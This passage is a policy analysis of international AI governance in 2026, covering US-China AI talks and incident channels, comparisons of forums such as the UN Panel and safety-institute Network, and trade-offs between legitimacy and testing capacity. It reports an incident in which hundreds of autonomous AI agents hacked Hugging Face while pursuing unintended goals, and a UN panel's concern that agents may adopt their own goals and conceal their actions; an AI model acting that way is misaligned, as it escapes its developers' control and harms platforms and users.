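China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In it, China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also wants AI to stay under human control, proposes testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and asks for a stronger voice for developing countries. A Chinese action plan of July 2025 again gave the UN a central role.

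The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. That objection would apply to a trusted-partners scheme, and Chinese officials could also apply it to the Network. The initiative's objection to unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains is evidently about American chip controls.

On paper, China is much closer than the United States to accepting a central body. But it has had to give up very little so far to support one, because American opposition makes such a body unlikely. In the initiative, China insists on respect for national sovereignty and doesn't offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. We will not know how much China would accept until somebody proposes an inspection that would affect a Chinese company.

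China dislikes joining organizations it did not help to found, but it has done so when the benefits were large. It joined the WTO in 2001 after about 15 years of negotiation, under rules that others had mostly written, and the Financial Action Task Force in 2007. WTO membership brought a large benefit by giving Chinese exporters more secure access to foreign markets. No AI forum currently offers China anything comparable. The obvious candidate would be access to advanced chips, which is what the United States is least willing to give.

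Chinese officials also judge proposals by how they would affect the race with the United States. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the Chinese government says it takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told them that China sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

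Washington and Beijing both want humans to stay in control of AI, and both guard their sovereignty. Neither has offered to let international inspectors into its laboratories. In 2026 they found it easier to make progress with each other than in any of the six forums.

### The talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed.

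During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators thought the Americans wanted to talk because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 other countries in Shanghai. This explanation flatters China, and the May agreement came before the Shanghai signing. Still, it suggests that some people in China value WAICO partly as a bargaining chip.

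On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, and he told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Their first AI dialogue took place within their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators who also handle tariffs have more to trade, but a dispute over soybeans or steel could now interrupt talks about AI safety.

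Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They would also speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they did not reach a formal AI agreement.

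Even the name of the dialogue differs between the two announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and wrote of a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government wrote "AI" in both places. Yet *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new term. The difference in wording could matter in an emergency if one side thought the channel was for any AI accident and the other thought it was only for the most powerful models.

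On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him warning that both sides should have "no illusions" about their differences. The exchange on testing would probably be the most useful item on the agenda for a future central body. Chinese testers do not take part in the Network, and officials from the two countries will need to understand each other's methods before they can trust each other's results.

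### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Exactly what they agreed on AI was unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a deal to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised how far apart they were.

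The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more restrained than either. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The account mentions no agreement on guardrails.

Bessent gave a more specific version the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account doesn't mention this either. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

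Such an understanding is worth having, and it extends the principle Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons. But other countries could not tell whether either army was following it, and the two governments might disagree on what "involved" means, since even an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in some sense. Trump and Xi could put more in writing at the Miami summit.

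### What remains unwritten

The incident channel is the part of the bilateral work most like what a central body would do, but most of its details are missing. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent gave no opening date in his November remarks (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting.

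In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether the American government should have alerted China depends on what the channel covers. The agents came from an American company, so if the channel is only for threats to national security, American officials could reasonably have said nothing. If it covers any serious loss of control over a model, they should have called at once, since the same thing might have happened to a Chinese developer.

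The company would also have known before the government did. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. An American official can pass on only what an American company has reported, so the channel will be slow unless both countries make their developers report serious incidents quickly.

Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases the problem was political rather than technical.

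Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He argues that the two countries can set up an alert system before they trust each other, because it requires only that they recognise their shared vulnerabilities. He wants them to name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, so that they can establish the facts early in a crisis. These are modest steps that wouldn't require either government to open laboratories to outsiders.

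Other countries would get nothing directly from the channel, even if an American or Chinese model was attacking their hospitals. But they could benefit if the two governments ever published a list of incidents that require an alert. A central body could then adopt the list for everyone, knowing that the two states hardest to persuade had already accepted it.

### The dispute over copied models

American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a White House memo, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three American agencies, including the NSA, named six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government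 was probably aware of what they were doing. China called the accusation groundless. Less than two weeks later, Bessent announced the AI dialogue.

The dispute has not stopped the two governments from talking, but it does limit what they can share. A company can distil a model through the same online service that any customer uses, and American officials already consider this a serious loss. They would object far more strongly to letting an inspectorate with Chinese members examine a model's weights. Even sharing testing methods could be difficult, because detailed methods may reveal which capabilities a government has found and how to bring them out.

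Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. The former American officials Chow interviewed defended the talks as a valuable way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Congress, but a Chinese official who reads it will wonder whether safety is the real purpose. An inspection that counted the chips in a Chinese data centre could also help the United States find gaps in its export controls.

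Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten those controls by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that the meeting was warm, with a brief hug, but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The next day, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

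### Is acceptability the binding constraint?

Many people who work on AI governance assume that no improvement in a central body's staff, budget or legal form will matter much until the United States and China agree to it. They reason that nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries, so a body that included neither would have very little to govern.

A body that included only one of the two countries would be asking it to accept limits while its rival carried on. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Even Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown that month for safety reasons, wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. If a leading American advocate of slowing down thinks this, an American government is very unlikely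 to accept binding limits without China. China is probably just as unlikely to accept them without the United States.

The main reply is that other countries have influence too. They can decide what companies sell in their markets, they supply important parts of the chip industry, and several have capable testers. Kratsios himself boasted that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use leading American AI platforms are outside the United States.

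### What a coalition without them could enforce

Suppose that the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada formed a coalition and passed identical laws. Nobody could offer a frontier model to their residents until one of their institutes had tested it, and developers would have to report serious incidents within three days. Together the five have more than 700 million people and an economy about as large as America's. All of them belong to the Network, so their testers have already agreed on some methods.

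An American company that sells access to its model online would probably comply, because it could not easily give up so many customers and would rather undergo one test than five. The EU has shown that this kind of pressure can work. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a model provider's worldwide turnover, and most of the large American developers signed its code of practice in 2025. The coalition could fine a company that hid an incident and order it to withdraw a dangerous model from the members' markets.

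The company would have other options, though. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and in 2024 it held back some of its models from Europe because it disliked the regulatory uncertainty. If a company withheld a model from the coalition's countries, people there would lose a product, but users elsewhere could still attack European networks with it. The American government could also forbid companies to show unreleased models to foreign testers, or threaten the coalition's members with tariffs.

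A Chinese company that published its model's weights would be harder to deal with. The coalition could forbid cloud providers from hosting the model and businesses from using it, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and criminals would ignore the ban.

The coalition would have the least power over models that companies use only internally. UK AISI warned Burnham about companies that use AI to build their next models, which they can do without selling anything. The coalition could require companies to provide information about such models before selling others, but its testers could not enter a building in California or Hangzhou to check the answers.

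A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. In theory, the coalition could withhold both from any country that rejected inspections. But its members would be threatening their own best companies and, if that country were the United States, the ally that protects most of them. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American parts. Data centres that already have their chips would keep running. The threat might also weaken over time. Bessent said China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, although he thought it was many years behind.

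The coalition could therefore regulate products in its own markets quite well, by setting standards, testing products and collecting incident reports. But it could not verify a limit on training or enforce a pause, because both depend on what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories.

### Positions that move

The American position has also changed often enough that acceptability may not be a fixed obstacle. In 2024 the United States and China each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The Trump administration later turned against the UN Panel after choosing not to block it, and endorsed a summit text a year after refusing one. Kratsios attacked a forum in February for its focus on risk, and by November Bessent was describing a channel for serious AI incidents as an achievement.

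The American position has some underlying consistency. Officials have accepted non-binding statements, technical work among partners and direct deals with China. They have resisted new institutions and anything that could grow into a regulator. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This suggests the United States might accept shared definitions and an exchange of warnings from several of the existing forums, but not an international inspectorate from any of them.

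The main obstacle to verification is probably getting both Washington and Beijing to accept the body that does it. For a scientific panel or a common reporting form, a lack of money or of information from companies is likely to cause trouble sooner. States that want a central body could start with the panel or the form without waiting for both powers, but if they settle all the rules before China joins, Chinese officials will see the body as another club founded by others.

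## Inclusive legitimacy against technical capacity

Other countries besides China could resent rules written in their absence. More than 180 UN members have no seat of their own in the Network, whose members employ some of the best government testers in the world. The UN is open to every state but has no laboratory for testing models. Anyone who wants a central body therefore seems to have to choose between a forum that most of the world accepts and one with technical expertise.

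### Two kinds of legitimacy

Legitimacy can mean that a body deserves its authority, which is a moral judgement, or that people believe it does, which researchers can measure. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) studies these beliefs, because an organisation that citizens accept may more easily raise money, take decisions and get states to comply.

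The usual starting point is the distinction between input and output legitimacy, which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew for the European Union. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they or their representatives took part in making it. Output legitimacy comes from results, so the World Health Organization might gain it by preventing epidemics, whoever took part in its decisions. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019) describes a third source, the quality of the process in between, which depends on whether officials are accountable and work in the open.

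Dellmuth and her co-authors tested whether procedure or performance matters more to legitimacy. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention and the International Monetary Fund. They randomly assigned people to treatment and control groups to isolate the effect of particular qualities, such as whether an organisation was democratic, expert or fair. Both procedure and performance changed people's views, so a new body would take a risk by relying on only one.

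These findings may not fully apply to AI. A wider range of qualities mattered for the Monetary Fund than for the Security Council or, especially, the climate convention, and an AI body could resemble any of the three. The respondents were also citizens judging long-established organisations. Governments, which would have to join an AI body first, may judge differently.

Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. Offering Washington and Beijing a veto might persuade them to join a central body, but it would also reduce that body's legitimacy.

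### The case for starting with capacity

The main argument for starting with testing institutes is speed. Dangerous capabilities can appear within months, while 193 governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty. The institutes also exist already, and developers trust a few of them enough to show them unreleased models. A body that began with two or three of these could examine a model in its first month. It could also keep test results secret, which matters when a result amounts to instructions for an attack.

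On this view legitimacy would follow. If the body caught a dangerous model before release, other countries would want to join it.

The best objection is that outsiders can only give credit for results they can see. When testers stop a dangerous release, the public sees nothing happen. If the testers also keep their findings secret, a government in Africa or the Caribbean has to take their success on trust, and it does not yet trust them. The secrecy that makes a small body useful therefore also slows its acceptance. The Network has published useful methods for two years without adding a member, which supports the objection.

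### The case for starting with inclusion

According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed in an interview at the November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. A contract could give Barbados that switch for the models it buys, but it would not protect the bank from an agent run in another country, so Barbados has an interest in rules that apply elsewhere.

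The first argument for inclusion is that countries like Barbados should have a say because they bear some of the risk of frontier AI without building any of it. Their leaders have also shown interest in the issue. At the UN's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

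Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. He added that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That figure looks too high, because it would leave at most 82 UN members with earlier experience, and 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. The gap in participation he described is still real, even if somewhat smaller.

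Inclusion also has practical benefits. States are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write, and a broad coalition controls more markets. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a country. The more countries impose that condition, the more sales a company loses by refusing. A large membership should also make it harder for one government or company to take over the body.

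This last claim is the weakest. Steffek warns in *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations* that some ways of widening participation can increase the power of strong states over weak ones, or of well-organised industry lobbies over everybody else. A small island state cannot send staff to every consultation as a large company can. Steffek therefore thinks an organisation may sometimes need to be shielded from outside input to serve the public.

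The UN Panel shows that universal backing does not guarantee independence. Governments widely agreed that its members should be independent of big technology companies. Yet four of the 40 have their main job at one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. None of this proves that anyone influenced the findings. But a panel without its own budget has to look for donors, and adding member states would not change that unless they also contributed money.

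### What Carnegie and Oxford Martin advised in 2024

Scientific assessment is the best test of the trade-off because governments have now tried both approaches. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss who should assess AI's risks. At the time, Britain was running what became the International AI Safety Report, and the UN was still negotiating its own panel.

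*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) concludes that no single institution could do the whole job. A report that covers only advanced AI frustrates countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits, while one that covers everything takes longer and gives governments more to argue about. Insisting on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest data, which companies hold. Involving governments in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the result but also lets them weaken it.

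They recommended two processes. The UN would publish a broad report every few years, which scientists and governments would write together, as they do at the IPCC. They thought negotiating the report would itself be valuable because the people involved would also deal with AI in other international forums and in their own countries. Independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with little government input and a permanent home outside the UN.

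To choose that home they compared three hosts on competence, independence, robustness against political disputes, and global inclusiveness:

- They rated the network of safety institutes strong on robustness, mixed on independence and weak on inclusiveness. Its competence was uncertain because the institutes were so new.
- The OECD got a strong rating for competence, thanks to its long record of annual expert reports, and mixed ratings for everything else.
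- The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was strong on independence and inclusiveness but mixed on robustness, and its competence was uncertain because it depends on project funding.

Under this proposal, the two reports would stay separate but connected. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the independent report each year, and the two could share advisers, staff or events. Their publication dates should not be tied together, since a dispute at the UN would then delay the independent report. The UN should also not rely on the independent report alone, because states that felt left out of it might reject the UN's work too.

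### How the advice has held up

The General Assembly created a panel of independent scientists inside the UN, a design that the 2024 paper had advised against. According to Tony Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

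So far, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not diluted the content on AI risks, though Pouget and colleagues had expected such a panel to do so. On 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the panel, explains that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system, not a laboratory. The agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them.

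People had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel's members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring. This analysis focuses closely on frontier AI, though it came from a panel whose *Preliminary Report* also covers agriculture, culture and child safety.

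The members released the brief quickly, but as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and one at the UN-backed biodiversity panel takes about three, partly because governments and experts review the drafts thoroughly. No government has had to defend the UN Panel's findings as its own, so the 2024 argument that a scientist-led UN panel gives up much of what makes the UN useful may still hold.

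The independent report has also continued between full editions, with an update on technical safeguards in November 2025, its second update that year. It still lacks the permanent international home that the 2024 paper recommended. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, make up its secretariat. The countries that nominate its advisers include China but not the United States, according to the list in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, so a technical body does not have to be American-led. The Network includes the United States but not China.

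The two processes are connected mainly through Yoshua Bengio, who has a leading role in both. Mila, which he founded, notes though that several others from its community contributed to the UN Panel's report. The 2024 proposal included shared experts among its suggested links, and this overlap has probably saved time. But if both reports reach the same conclusion, a sceptical government can question how independent the second one is. An attack on Bengio's reputation would also hurt both processes.

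The advice to keep two linked tracks is therefore still sound, though partly for new reasons. In 2024 the independent report seemed necessary because the UN would be slow. Now the report is useful mainly for its technical depth, and having both tracks is insurance in case a vote in New York ends the Panel or a budget cut in London ends the report. The report would be a better second opinion if it had a written agreement with the Panel and the two had different chairs.

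The 2024 paper proposed that governments negotiate within the UN's scientific process, but they now do so in the Global Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the political track and the Panel as its scientific backbone. Ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will lead the consultations before the meeting on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task will be difficult because their predecessors reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

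### Rating the six forums

Rough scores can show whether the choice between inclusion and capacity changes which forum looks best. The scores below are illustrative judgements, and another reader could reasonably move many of them by a point. A 0 means the forum offers a central body nothing to build on, and a 3 means it offers about as much as the body would need to begin work. Members' own resources count only where the forum already uses them. The scores leave out acceptability to the United States and China, which is a separate condition.

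| Forum | Membership | Technical capacity | Legitimacy | Room to expand the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | 3: every UN member can take part | 1: leading experts, but no laboratory or right to see models | 3: 117 states appointed the experts and two voted against | 2: resolutions can add tasks, but inspections need a treaty |
| The Network | 1: ten members, without China or India | 2: members have skilled testers, but the Network has none of its own | 1: sound methods, but few poorer countries help to write them | 1: easy to change, but its directors cannot commit states |
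| OECD and GPAI | 2: 46 countries and the EU, without China | 1: good policy data, but no testing of frontier models | 2: lawmakers copy its definition, but most poor countries have no vote | 2: the OECD Council can create agencies, but any member can block one |
| Summit series | 3: both powers and dozens of other countries attend | 1: a respected scientific report, but no permanent staff | 1: many countries endorse its texts, but nobody checks the promises | 1: a host can add any subject, and the next can drop it |
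| WAICO | 1: 38 founding members, without the United States or India | 0: no testers yet | 1: many African members, but no results so far | 2: its Council can create bodies, but inspections probably need an amendment |
| G20 | 2: both powers and most large economies, but few poor countries | 0: no staff | 1: a few large economies decide for everyone else | 2: leaders can pass work to another body, but cannot bind anyone |

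There are at least three sensible ways to combine the ratings: adding them up, adding them up with capacity counted twice, or judging each forum only by its lowest rating.

| Forum | Equal weights (out of 12) | Capacity doubled (out of 15) | Weakest test (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | 9 (1st) | 10 (1st) | 1 (joint 1st) |
| OECD and GPAI | 7 (2nd) | 8 (2nd) | 1 (joint 1st) |
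| Summit series | 6 (3rd) | 7 (joint 3rd) | 1 (joint 1st) |
| The Network | 5 (joint 4th) | 7 (joint 3rd) | 1 (joint 1st) |
| G20 | 5 (joint 4th) | 5 (5th) | 0 (joint 5th) |
| WAICO | 4 (6th) | 4 (6th) | 0 (joint 5th) |

Doubling the weight of capacity brings the Network level with the summits but leaves the UN ahead. Even the Network scores only 2 for capacity, one point more than the UN, while the UN leads it by five points on the other three tests combined. If capacity counts *w* times, the UN scores 8 + *w* and the Network 3 + 2*w*, so the Network catches up only when *w* reaches 5, and few people would argue that capacity matters five times as much as membership.

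But the UN's lead is less secure than this suggests. Someone who counts the laboratories of the Network's members as part of its capacity might give it a 3 on that test, and someone troubled by American opposition might give the UN a 2 for legitimacy. If both scores change and capacity counts double, the two forums tie at 9. The tests also overlap, since much of the UN's legitimacy comes from its membership. With equal weights, averaging legitimacy and membership into one test would cut the UN's lead over the Network from four points to two.

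A deeper problem with adding scores is that a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for a scientific panel, which can do useful work with few staff, but not for verification, because a forum with 193 member states and no inspectors cannot check anything. Rating each forum by its lowest score suits verification better, and no forum then gets more than 1.

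On these ratings, the UN and the Network would complement each other. The UN rates lowest on capacity, the only test on which the Network rates above 1. If they combined and kept the better of their two ratings on each test, they would score 3, 2, 3 and 2. No single forum rates nearly as well, but to reach those scores, the two would have to share what they have.

### How much of the trade-off is inherent

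An organisation with 193 members can still employ good testers. The UN has no AI laboratory because governments have not paid for one. An institute the size of Britain's would cost roughly $90 million a year, or around 3 per cent of the UN's regular budget. The UN also wastes some of the expertise it has. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations by fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to protect their own roles.

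The Network's small size is also a choice, since its members could agree to admit others at their next meeting. More members could even improve its testing. Evaluations can mislead when the test environment differs from the real world, according to an article the OECD published in July, and a tester in Nairobi or Bridgetown knows things about local languages and habits that a tester in London does not. Schmidt suggests in a working paper on the EU that different kinds of legitimacy could reinforce each other in a "virtuous circle". Local testing is a case where participation would improve the results.

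Two parts of the trade-off are harder to remove. Governments that insist on approving a text will slow it down, however good the staff are. Secrets also become less safe as more governments hold them. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a dangerous test method in a given year, independently of the others. With ten governments, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 193, it is about 86 per cent. Real governments differ a great deal, but each additional one still raises the risk.

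This calculation, though, depends on how many governments hold the secret rather than how many are members. A universal organisation can limit access to a few people, as the IAEA does with its inspectors' detailed findings. The trade-off between legitimacy and capacity therefore comes mostly from how states now fund and staff their forums, and the rest mainly concerns who may see sensitive material.

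### Ways to join inclusion with expertise

The quickest way to give an inclusive body some technical skill is to second testers to it. A national institute would lend staff to a UN unit for a year or two and keep paying them. A Kenyan or Brazilian tester could also spend a year at a well-equipped institute and then go home to train others.

A seconded tester paid by the British government may hesitate to criticise a British company, and poor countries cannot afford to second anyone. The unit should therefore pay its own staff as soon as it can, and mix nationalities in each team until then. The Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed would be a natural source of funding for testers from poorer countries. Secondment would still not give the unit access to unreleased models.

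Regional evaluation centres would depend less on such access. A Caribbean centre could test models already on sale, in local creoles and for local uses such as banking or health advice. A brief released by the UN Panel on 22 November found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages. The 2024 Carnegie paper suggested regional institutes for countries that cannot afford their own. The pools of AI chips that participants proposed in Bridgetown could supply the computing power. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Mottley called safety and inclusion inseparable because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

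A regional centre would need to show that its results are reliable. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons handles this problem by sending samples only to laboratories that pass its regular proficiency tests. An AI body could send every centre the same model with a known flaw and approve those that find it. The centres could start with the Network's guidance on automated tests. Poorer countries could end up testing chatbots for mistakes in creole while a few rich ones dealt with everything dangerous, so some centres should eventually qualify for harder work.

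For that harder work, a central body could give different groups different amounts of information. The public would learn whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Member governments would also learn what kind of capability it had and how to defend against it. Only a few cleared testers would see the prompts, the full results and the model itself. Companies might share more under such rules. In a related proposal by Pouget and colleagues, trusted intermediaries would collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before passing it on.

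Governments outside the inner group would have to trust what the cleared testers told them. This would be easier if some of the testers came from countries without frontier developers and were chosen by those countries. The body should also publish results once the methods are no longer dangerous, so that outsiders can check whether the verdicts were right.

An emergency needs a different rule. If an AI agent is attacking banks, a government that cannot see the model still needs to know how to recognise and block the attack. The body should send that information to every member at once, including those with no cleared testers, even if it withholds all details of how the agent works.

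## Expand one forum, divide the work or found a new body

Secondments, regional centres and emergency warnings all need somebody to organise them. The most prominent request for such a body is the September call, which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
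- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

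The third demand leaves open whether the new institution would develop from an existing one or operate alongside it, so a government that only wants a stronger UN Panel could sign, as could one that wants a new treaty. The first demand is addressed to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory. It also covers only testing before deployment, which could leave out models that a company uses internally.

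At publication, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the call, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One of the 22 was the president of the European Commission. A day later, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By mid-October the total was more than 30, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) by the internet-policy specialist Komaitis. Komaitis describes the coalition as mostly European, but its supporters do not all belong to one camp. The first signatories included Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which had signed the WAICO agreement two months earlier, and half of the Network's ten members also signed the call.

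The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which together have nearly all the frontier developers and the best-equipped government testers, had not signed the September call when it was published. In November, Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Call, which cites the September call as part of its groundwork. The version of the Paris Call in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, up from six in the Canadian version. The signatories committed to common evaluation and early warning, but on a new institution they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help.

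States that want more than this could enlarge one forum, divide the work among several, or found a new organisation.

### Enlarging one forum's mandate

To expand a forum, some of its members draft the new task and its governing body approves it. The members then find money and staff, and governments pass any national laws they need to do their part. Who must consent depends on the forum. A majority vote is usually enough in the UN General Assembly, while any OECD member can block a decision by objecting.

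A modest new task might take a year or two to set up. The UN Panel, which only reviews existing research, published its first report 22 months after states promised to create it. Inspection powers would probably take much longer, since the IAEA's took forty years to build up.

An expansion is most likely to fail by stopping halfway. Members tend to agree first on additions that require little of them, such as a voluntary register or a new committee. Each addition makes the forum look more like a central body and so weakens the case for a treaty, but none of them gives testers access to laboratories. A powerful member that dislikes the expansion can also leave. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), lists the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization among the events that have undermined international institutions.

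### Dividing the work

States could instead leave each forum with the job it does best. The Network would test models, the OECD would define and record incidents, the UN Panel would explain the findings to everyone, and the UN or the G20 would bring governments together.

The governments would first agree on which forum does what. The forums would then need written agreements on which findings one must pass to another, how quickly the recipient must respond, who pays and who may see secret material. Each forum would change its rules to accept these duties, and ideally all would rehearse the procedure before they needed it.

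The Paris signatories have made a small start by agreeing to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. But the declaration doesn't name anyone to run the repository or set a date for it.

Dividing the work makes consent easier to get because each forum's members approve only their own part. Several groups of governments still have to agree, however. The Network has no legal form, so its members would have to sign for it. A basic set of agreements might take about a year, which would make this the fastest of the three routes.

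If the work is divided, every forum can do its job and still nothing happens. During the Syrian civil war, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could confirm chemical weapons use but had no mandate to say who was responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the organisation to name the culprits. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, but Russia shielded Syria in the Council and in 2017 vetoed the team's renewal. The following year the organisation's members voted 82 to 24 to let it name culprits itself. The failed division of labour thus led to a larger mandate for one body, but only after several years.

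### Founding a new organisation

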